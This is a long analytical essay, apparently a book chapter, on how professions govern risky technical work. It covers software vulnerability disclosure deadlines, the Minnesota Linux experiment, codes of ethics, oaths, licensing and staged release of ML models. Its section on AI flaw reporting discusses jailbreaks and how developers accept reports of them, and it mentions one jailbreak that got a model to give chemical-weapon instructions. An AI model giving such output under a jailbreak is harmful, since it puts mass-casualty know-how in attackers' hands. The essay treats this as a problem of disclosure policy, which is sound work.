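Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors only seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using. Willis (2025), who announced the most recent change to the policy, explained that phone owners are still at risk after a chip supplier repairs its code, because the phone's manufacturer has to put the repair into an update.

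No governing body approved these deadlines. Google applied the 90-day limit to all its researchers and invited others to copy its policy word for word. When Google (2015) explained the policy, it cited existing limits of 90 days at Yahoo and 120 days at the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to vendors.

Formal standards developed alongside these policies. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published one in 2013 on how vendors should investigate and repair flaws (ISO/IEC 30111) and another in 2014 on how vendors should receive reports and tell users (ISO/IEC 29147). Both are voluntary, but the European Union has since made part of the norm compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products to have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability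 Policy Map*.

### Why vendors and researchers comply

Vendors comply mainly because the researcher will publish anyway. An employer can replace an engineer who refuses to sign, but replacing a researcher would not help a vendor, because the researcher would still know about the flaw. The threat is also credible, since Project Zero had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases when it last updated its account. The best-known extensions were for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws for which it allowed 216 days.

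Researchers follow disclosure norms partly for money. A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw under the vendor's rules, and Netscape offered one for its web browser in 1995. Companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run these programmes for many vendors. They keep a record of each researcher's reports, so a careless researcher can lose later work. A researcher who publishes a flaw without warning the vendor may lose the payment and the goodwill of colleagues, but no one can stop her from working.

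Security researchers may also worry about prosecution. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and testing someone else's system can look much like breaking into it. On 19 May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Finding flaws in order to extort a product's owners does not qualify.

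The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the policy a "good start" that did not go far enough. The policy restrains federal prosecutors, but a vendor can still sue, a state can still prosecute under its own law, and a later administration can withdraw it. France put protection into law in 2016, but only for people who act in good faith and report the flaw exclusively to the national cybersecurity agency.

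### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Vendors usually meet Project Zero's deadlines. When the team started in 2014, some fixes took six months or more, but in 2019 vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported under deadline, according to Willis (2020). Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, vendors resolved 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a patch.

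Vendors took an average of 61 days to fix flaws between 2019 and 2021, according to Project Zero figures quoted in *Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix reported security vulnerabilities*. Project Zero also found that one vendor had become 40% faster over seven years. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that the Zero Day Initiative saw a similar improvement in nine years of its own data and cut its disclosure deadline from 180 days to 120.

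Both organisations were judging their own policies, and neither had a comparable group of flaws without a deadline. Vendors might have become faster anyway as they hired more security staff and automated their updates. Some vendors also told Project Zero that they gave its reports priority over reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

Academic evidence also suggests that publication speeds up patching. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC and by SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They measured the effect of publication, not of a deadline, but a deadline works by threatening publication.

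A faster patch is worth less if publication helps attackers in the meantime. Project Zero argues that publishing the few flaws still unpatched at its deadline makes little difference, because turning a report into a working attack takes considerable skill, and anyone with that skill could usually find another way in. This argument was reasonable for most of the team's history, but it depends on attacks being hard to build.

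Google does not always meet the deadline itself. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's list showed six flaws still unrepaired after 90 days, five of them in Android or Google's Pixel phones.

### Selling a flaw instead of reporting it

A researcher can also sell a flaw to someone who wants to use it. Brokers buy flaws and sell them to governments, whose police and intelligence agencies use them to break into phones and computers. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Such sales are generally legal in the United States, subject to export controls. The buyer usually insists on secrecy, because the flaw loses most of its value once the vendor fixes it.

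The norm of coordinated disclosure does not prevent a researcher from selling a flaw to a broker for a larger payment. Colleagues may disapprove, but they rarely find out, and the broker needs only one willing seller. Governments also choose whether to disclose the flaws they discover. In 2017 the US government published the procedure its agencies use to decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it for their own use. Official policy therefore explicitly allows agencies to withhold flaws, which the norm discourages.

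### The Minnesota experiment on Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Anyone may propose a change, called a patch, and experienced developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. In August 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota began testing whether maintainers would notice deliberate bugs. They sent five patches from two accounts under false names, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, and wrote a paper about the results.

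Other researchers complained that autumn, but the maintainers did not act until the following April. By then, another developer at the university had sent them a faulty patch produced by an experimental bug-finding tool (Corbet, 2021, *An update on the UMN affair*), and the maintainers suspected a second experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned contributions from the whole university and called for a review of everything it had sent.

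The university had contributed nearly 400 patches since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* reports that more than 80 developers helped check them and that Kroah-Hartman reversed 37. None of the deliberate bugs had reached the main version of the kernel. The Linux Foundation's advisory board also concluded that the patches that provoked the ban seemed to be honest work. By then the researchers had apologised and withdrawn their paper. In May the university described the experiment as "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

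People disagreed about how serious the offence was. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the researchers who had complained in 2020 argued that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm, and that academics may not decide for themselves whether an experiment on people is ethical. Another commenter compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. The comparison fails because a company has authority over its own systems and a manager approves the test, whereas nobody responsible for Linux had approved the experiment.

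The maintainers could not revoke anyone's licence, but they could withhold something the university's researchers wanted, and they withheld it from people who had done nothing wrong as well as those who had. The same penalty would not worry a spy or a criminal, who could return under another name.

Even here, the maintainers objected to the deception, not to research on how bugs get into Linux. The advisory board proposed a guide to good practice for researchers who work with kernel developers. Coordinated disclosure similarly governs how researchers release findings and seldom requires anyone to turn down work. A researcher who follows it waits a few months, then publishes under her own name and perhaps collects a bounty, whereas Grace Pierce gave up her job over the saccharin formula. The small sacrifice involved probably did much to help the norm spread without a licensing board, but it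 also makes the norm weak evidence that researchers would refuse a project altogether.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Someone who finds a flaw in a general-purpose AI model has fewer places to report it than someone who finds one in conventional software. The flaw may be an ordinary security hole, a tendency to give dangerous mental health advice, or a jailbreak, which is a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The same flaw often affects several companies' models. A researcher who looks for flaws may break a company's terms of use.

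*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a paper by 34 authors that proposed borrowing practices from software security. Researchers would fill in a standard report with instructions for reproducing the flaw and figures on how often it occurs. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed published rules, and would pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected and set a date for publication.

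A year later, much of this was still missing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. The group found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. After consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it built a form that can send one report to many recipients. When the form launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

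Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, described what each large developer offered in August 2026 to an outsider with a jailbreak:

| Developer | Way to report a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with selected participants and a non-disclosure agreement; open, unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of one model, with no such agreement |
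| OpenAI | Bounty for the same kinds of weapons, with selected participants and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Outside its disclosure programme; users can send feedback within the product |
| Meta | Outside its disclosure programme |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Outside its bounty programme; an email address |

Both authors have tried to use these channels. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

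They object most to the non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from discussing a jailbreak without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy is easy to justify while a jailbreak still works, since publishing it could help someone build a weapon. It is harder to justify once the jailbreak is fixed, or when it prevents a researcher from warning another company with the same problem. Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a flaw before the researcher publishes it, and the threat of publication made software vendors act faster. These agreements remove that threat by letting the company block publication.

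Google has argued that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true of different jailbreaks. But a disclosure deadline suits a flaw that a vendor can fully fix, whereas a model's safeguards may stop one version of a jailbreak and miss the next.

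### When AI finds the flaws

AI has also put pressure on the original norm, because people can now find flaws in ordinary software much faster than maintainers can repair them. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software and reported 1,596 verified flaws in about nine weeks of 2026, or about 25 a day. Maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5 a day. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) takes these figures from an analysis by Tuskira, a security company. Only about 6% of the flaws had a patch when Tuskira counted, although maintainers may have repaired others without announcing it.

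Outside firms checked some of the reports and confirmed about 91% of those as real. Earlier, junk reports had led the volunteers who maintain curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, to stop paying bounties on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the quality of reports then improved, but they kept coming in large numbers and each one took hours or days to assess. Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026 after a surge in invalid ones and plans to reconsider early in 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

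Duplicate reports are a more basic threat to the norm, because an embargo, the period of secrecy before publication, works only if few people know about the flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. In the invented example above, attackers had a 1% chance of finding the flaw each week, or 12% over 13 weeks. If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 10%, the chance over 13 weeks rises to about 75%.

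Anand wants researchers to set shorter deadlines. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking software HAProxy, goes further and calls embargoes "pointless" for flaws that widely available tools can find. AI also weakens Project Zero's argument that publishing an unrepaired flaw does little harm, because attackers now need less time and skill to exploit it. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, defends a process run by people and based on trust, however fast AI becomes.

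A shorter deadline makes sense for a large company that could repair a flaw sooner but has other priorities. It would help less with a volunteer project that already works as fast as it can, and more flaws might simply become public before anyone has repaired them. Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline. On 25 August 2026 it reported 14 flaws in Apple's image software, and by 3 November Apple had fixed four of them.

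Some maintainers now expect more from the people who report flaws. GitHub, which hosts software projects, requires evidence that a flaw in its own service has a real effect on security, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has asked anyone who finds a bug with AI to write a patch for it too.

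## Do codes, oaths and licences change what programmers do?

Security researchers developed coordinated disclosure without a licensing board. Computing associations have also tried the methods of older professions: a code of ethics, a pledge for graduates and, in the United States, a licence. None of these has yet given programmers much power to refuse unsafe work.

### The ACM's code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the largest association of computing professionals, with roughly 100,000 members. It adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and the current version in June 2018. ACM (2018) tells computing professionals to avoid harm, which it defines as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. They must report any sign that a system might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to blow the whistle, but they should investigate carefully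 first, because a mistaken report can also do harm.

Other passages cover whether to do the work at all. A professional's own ethical judgment "should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". If misuse or harm is predictable, the best choice may be not to build the system. Machine learning systems require "extraordinary care". If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess those risks often or not deploy it.

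That last rule seems to cover most large AI models, because their developers regularly discover abilities they had not predicted. But a company can satisfy it by reassessing the risks often, and the code sets no level of risk at which reassessment stops being enough. A researcher who wants to refuse the work and a colleague who carries on with it can therefore both cite the code.

The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society wrote a separate, stricter code for software engineers in the late 1990s. Under this code, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe. This duty closely resembles that of a licensed engineer who seals drawings, but no general law requires a software engineer's approval before a company releases a product.

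Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2*, objected to the rule on deliberate harm in the ACM's 2018 code. Under the code, professionals who build harm into a system must make sure the harm is ethically justified, but they do not have to get that judgment from anyone outside the project. The ACM illustrates the rule with an invented case in which security specialists write a program to destroy the services of a web host that shelters criminals. The ACM considers this acceptable if the specialists take care not to damage the host's innocent customers.

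The ACM had a reason to allow some deliberate harm, since a flat ban would have forbidden its members to attack even a criminal network. But Becker's objection matters when an engineer refuses to work on a weapon that her manager thinks is justified, because the code does not settle which of them is right. The AMA's rule on executions avoids this problem by listing the acts it forbids.

### Who enforces the code

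The ACM's heaviest penalty is expulsion. Under its 2022 procedures, it could also send a letter of admonishment, suspend a member, or temporarily ban someone from its conferences or publications. If the accused member contested the case before the full governing council, three quarters of all council members had to agree on the verdict and the penalty. The proceedings were confidential, but the ACM could announce the result to its members.

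Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, reported in about 2023 that the ACM received five to ten complaints a year under its code. Two to five of these were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate, or one for every 20,000 to 50,000 members. The ACM received about another hundred complaints a year about publications.

The procedures also let the ACM's chief executive and the chair of its ethics committee decline a complaint if another organisation had a more substantial interest in the dispute, as an employer often would. Retaliation against a person who complained in good faith was a breach of the code under the procedures, but the ACM can punish only the individual who retaliates and cannot order a company to give someone her job back.

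A ban from ACM publications could hurt an academic computer scientist. It would matter less to most machine learning researchers, because other organisations run NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences.

### Testing the code on programmers

A code without penalties could still change behaviour if it made people think harder. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The students came from a third-year university course and received extra credit for taking part. A survey company recruited the professionals, who all had at least five years' experience and were mostly over 40.

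Each participant imagined starting a job as lead developer at an invented company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that it was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios in random order and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

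The researchers took most of the scenarios from questions that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and reporting a problem. They based two on recent scandals. In one, the participant had to decide whether to write software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to reduce their pollution only when they detected an official inspection. Some of Volkswagen's software engineers had raised objections with managers but had not gone to the authorities.

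McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals. The answers to the Volkswagen scenario were typical:

| Group | Would write the cheating software |
|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Students not shown it | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 (43%) |
| Professionals not shown it | 21 of 56 (38%) |

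Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write it, although 100 had said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the Volkswagen scenario, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of professionals in the share who were willing runs from about 13 percentage points lower to about 24 points higher. If the code had persuaded one professional in ten to refuse, the experiment could easily have missed it. On some other scenarios, the code had little room to help. For example, only 11 of the 105 professionals would have copied company data onto a personal drive.

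The comparison group had also read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what a few minutes spent reading the code adds to a general statement of good intentions. It could not measure the effect of studying a code for years and seeing colleagues act on it. The choices were also imaginary, so nobody risked a job by refusing or earned anything by agreeing.

Earlier research on codes in other occupations had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on one from 1998, in which business students who saw a company code made much the same choices as those who did not. They cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no effect. Their own result is a good reason to doubt that giving programmers a code will change their decisions much. NC State (2018) reported that Murphy-Hill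 still thought the ACM was right to keep its code up to date, but wanted to know what else the profession could do.

The researchers also tested whether knowing about a scandal changed people's choices. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories. None of them would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A story about engineers who went along with wrongdoing, and the consequences, may influence people more than a principle does. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned it, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison with working developers.

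### Moral reminders and oaths

People who take an oath make a promise, which they don't do by just reading a code. Many professions use oaths for that reason. The ACM's ethics committee recommends that teachers promote the Pledge of the Computing Professional, which some universities offer to graduates. Psychologists have tested oaths and moral reminders mostly on small acts of cheating for money.

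In a famous experiment published in 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked some students to recall the Ten Commandments and others to recall ten books they had read at school. The students then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. Two students, drawn by lot, would receive $10 for every grid they claimed to have solved. Among those who could keep their answer sheets, and so exaggerate without being caught, the books group claimed 4.22 grids on average and the Commandments group 2.77. The researchers thought that people cheat as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder reduces that amount.

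The result did not replicate. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, following a plan the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis, of 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, those who recalled the Commandments claimed slightly more grids than the comparison group, by 0.11 (95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more).

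In the original experiment, students in the books group who could cheat claimed 1.16 more grids than those who could not, but in the replication the gap was only 0.15. If hardly anyone was cheating in the replication, the reminder had little cheating to prevent. The replication gives good grounds for discarding the 2008 result, but it is weaker evidence about whether reminders would help where cheating is common.

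In an influential 2012 paper, researchers claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. A later replication failed, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers showed that one of its experiments contained fabricated data.

The best evidence for oaths comes from a much larger trial. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned a little money by sorting numbers and reported their own income. They paid a 35% tax on whatever they reported, which went to the Red Cross. Some took no oath, while others ticked a box beside an oath or typed it out.

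Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect, raising the share of income people reported by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The raw averages for some of the oaths show how much the wording mattered:

| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To earn my fellow citizens' trust, I will be honest in this study | 82.7% | 28.8% |
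| I swear upon my honour to be honest in this study | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| I will be honest in this study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| I understand that dishonesty reduces what the Red Cross gets, and I will be honest | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| I understand that misreporting is forbidden, and I will be honest | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| I will be honest when reporting my final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

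(The table paraphrases the oaths.)

The most effective oath named the exact act and the moment when people would be tempted. It reduced the share of owed tax lost to dishonesty from 21.9% to 11.6%. Appeals to honour and trust did much less. The geneticists' letter and the AMA's rule on executions were similarly specific.

The average effect was small. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, and a value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Together, the oaths had a *d* of 0.09. The most effective of the 21 had a *d* of 0.17 after a correction for the luck that probably helped it rank first. Zickfeld and colleagues also cite a review of 124 earlier results, which found an average *d* of 0.27, or as little as 0.14 after allowing for journals' preference for publishing positive findings.

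### Why refusing an employer is harder

These experiments involved tiny sums. The 953 people in the no-oath group evaded about £41.50 in tax in total, or roughly 4p each. Keeping their promise cost participants almost nothing, and nobody would be angry with them for it. A programmer who refuses an assignment may lose their salary and has to defend the decision to a manager who wants the work done.

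People in the tax game also knew what the honest answer was, but the managers at Morton Thiokol apparently believed that the evidence against launching *Challenger* was inconclusive, so an oath of honesty might not have stopped them from recommending the launch. An oath to avoid unsafe work helps only people who already recognise that the work is unsafe. The researchers in Zickfeld's trial knew exactly how participants could cheat, so the best wording could name the act, but anyone writing an oath for AI researchers has to guess years in advance what a dangerous project will look like.

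Honesty in the game also had a guaranteed result, because every pound of income that a participant reported sent another 35p to the Red Cross. A programmer who refuses work cannot be sure of preventing it, since the employer can often find someone else to do it. Programmers who expect this have less reason to keep an expensive promise.

Still, the experiments leave out features that might make a professional oath stronger. Participants made their promises alone, and to strangers. A graduate at a pledge ceremony makes the promise in front of teachers and classmates, and may later work with people who made the same one. Employees of Dutch banks have had to take an oath since 2015, and a disciplinary body can fine those who break the rules that go with it or temporarily bar them from banking. Luegenbiehl and Davis's argument about engineering codes depends on colleagues who would also refuse.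 Neither the tax game nor the scenarios tested whether such colleagues make a difference.

### Texas starts to license software engineers

A licence could provide the penalty that the ACM's code lacks. On 17 June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first American state board to recognise software engineering as a branch of engineering it would license. No examination in the subject existed, so the first applicants had to qualify through long experience and references from other engineers. Donald Bagert, a professor at Texas Tech University, received the first licence that autumn. By 2002 the state had licensed only a few dozen software engineers.

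Supporters of licensing pointed out that software already controlled aircraft and medical equipment, and that almost anyone could write it. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with faulty software, had given six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Patients could not judge the software, just as people crossing a bridge cannot judge its beams. A licence would show that a person had a minimum of training, and a board could revoke it for negligence.

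David Parnas, a computer scientist in Canada, was among the best-known supporters. In 1985 he had resigned from a panel advising the US government on a planned missile defence system because he believed nobody could ever make its software trustworthy. He thought that people who build software for critical systems should have an engineer's education and legal responsibility.

### The ACM withdraws

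The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had been working together since 1993 to establish software engineering as a profession, partly through a guide to the body of knowledge a qualified practitioner should have. After Texas acted, the two associations disagreed about where this work was leading. In May 1999 the ACM's council declared that licensing software engineers was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. In June 2000 the ACM left the joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to licensing.

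The council objected to licensing mainly because no agreed body of knowledge could guarantee safe software. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a beam and compare it with a published standard. Software engineers had useful methods for reducing errors, but an examiner could not infer from a candidate's knowledge that her programs would be reliable. The council therefore feared that a licence would give the public false assurance.

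It also thought that a system designed for civil engineers suited software badly. Applicants normally had to pass a general engineering examination covering subjects such as thermodynamics, which many excellent programmers had never studied. An ACM task force on safety-critical software opposed licensing for that kind of software too. One of its leaders was Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents.

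Supporters replied that no licence guarantees good results. Doctors had licences long before they could cure most diseases, and a medical board can still discipline a doctor who ignores what the profession does know. This is a fair answer to a demand for certainty, but it is weaker when practitioners disagree about which precautions matter, because a board then has no settled standard for judging negligence. Anyone who wanted to license AI engineers would face the same difficulty.

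### An examination that almost nobody took

Texas and the IEEE Computer Society continued without the ACM. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) sets the licensing examinations for all the states. After enough state boards asked for a software examination, NCEES agreed to create one and first offered it in April 2013.

Only 81 people took the NCEES software examination in its first five sittings, about 16 per sitting, although the United States has more than a million software developers. NCEES reviews any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. In March 2018 it announced that it would drop the software examination after April 2019.

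The low number shows that developers saw no advantage in a licence. Most of them worked on their own employers' products, and the industrial exemption usually let them do so without one. Candidates also generally needed several years of supervised experience, often under a licensed engineer, and few software companies employed one. There were never enough licensed software engineers to judge whether licensing would make programs safer.

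The software engineering licence gave its holders almost no power to stop unsafe work, because no release needed an engineer's seal. If a licensed engineer refused to approve a release, the company could replace her with someone who had no licence and still sell the product legally. To change this, states would have had to reserve some software work for licence holders, and the companies that would have had to hire them had good reason to object.

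Canadian provinces license software engineers and restrict the title. Alberta's regulator went to court to stop technology firms from giving the title to unlicensed staff. The firms complained that the rule made it harder to recruit, and in late 2023 the province changed the law so that people could call themselves software engineers without a licence.

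## Publication norms in machine learning from GPT-2 to today

Machine learning researchers usually publish their methods, and often their finished models, for anyone to use. Since 2019, some have tried to make exceptions for work that might be misused. The first widely noticed attempt came from OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write text. OpenAI had trained four versions. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and wrote the most coherent text. OpenAI published a paper on the method and released the smallest version, but withheld the other three and the training data.

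Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It chose a staged release, publishing the four versions in order of size:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
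| February | 124 million | A paper on the method |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It also let four outside groups study the larger versions of GPT-2, including one at Cornell University that tested whether readers believed the generated text. Under its standard agreement, a partner had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

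Solaiman and colleagues found no direct misuse of GPT-2 on public forums. Some people discussed misusing it, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by mid-May. OpenAI could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The findings could therefore mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

### Was it publicity?

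Many researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. It had shown GPT-2 to journalists before the announcement, and headlines soon called the model too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing other scientists from checking its results. She also thought OpenAI was exaggerating how new its model was, since other groups were working on similar ones.

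OpenAI did benefit from the attention. It set up a profit-making arm that March, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. That gives OpenAI a possible motive but doesn't show that its concern was insincere. From the start, it had called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. Nine months later it released the whole model and reported finding little misuse, which would be surprising if its warnings had been a publicity campaign.

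The publicity may have worked against the stated aim, though. Solaiman and colleagues thought the press coverage had led people to discuss how to misuse GPT-2. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous method therefore has a reason not to announce it is doing so, but other laboratories can't follow its example unless they know about it.

### Why the delay lasted only months

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had built his own version of GPT-2 and intended to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Leahy did not think GPT-2 itself was much of a threat, but he wanted the field to get used to being careful before somebody built a dangerous model. About a year later he helped found EleutherAI, a group that trained large language models and published them for anyone to download.

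Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University, by contrast, published a model the same size as the largest GPT-2 in August, partly to show that people outside a big laboratory could do it. They used roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger language model, CTRL, in September. By the time OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November, anybody could already download a comparable model.

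OpenAI had described its method publicly, so any willing pair among thousands of competent people could replicate the model with some computing time. In 1974, geneticists had asked every laboratory to wait, and most of the laboratories that could do the experiments depended on the same funder. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed only its own model and hoped others would follow.

A few other groups also limited their releases. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their model for writing fake news articles, GROVER, in stages. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, withheld some of its own. Each group made its own decision, often without knowing what the others planned. Before announcing GPT-2 in February 2019, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were about to publish similar models. Afterwards, it mostly failed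 to find out how close others were to copying GPT-2.

Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended that laboratories tell each other more about unpublished work. They also wanted a principled way to weigh benefits against risks, and easier ways to share models with outside researchers. They acknowledged that every extra partner made a leak more likely.

Leaks later cut short two other staged releases. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, which let people use it on the company's computers without having a copy. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the model's weights 12 days later. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model independently. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week a copy was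 circulating publicly. A developer can shut down a hosted service but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

### NeurIPS asks about consequences

The NeurIPS conference tried to influence everyone who submitted a paper. In 2018 Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and several colleagues had proposed that reviewers require authors to discuss the harm their work might do. At the end of 2019, a NeurIPS paper on generating faces from voice recordings provoked an argument about whether such research should exist. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Google, objected that the system would probably misrepresent transgender people and could be used for surveillance.

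For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply to them. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and researchers effectively opted out in about 10% of papers. Theorists did so most often, at 25%, compared with 1% of people who studied the social aspects of machine learning.

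Ashurst and colleagues also counted words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They called this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely and saw much the same tilt. Some authors mentioned only benefits, and others added a brief warning at the end. Many of the most common subjects were technical:

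| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalisability (whether a method works in other settings) | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability (whether people can understand a model's workings) | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6% |
| Media, especially misinformation | 6% |

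Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors argued their method merely improved on existing ones, so it would not let anyone do harm that was impossible before. This is the substitution argument applied to publication. It may well be true of each paper, but many small improvements can together make a dangerous system possible.

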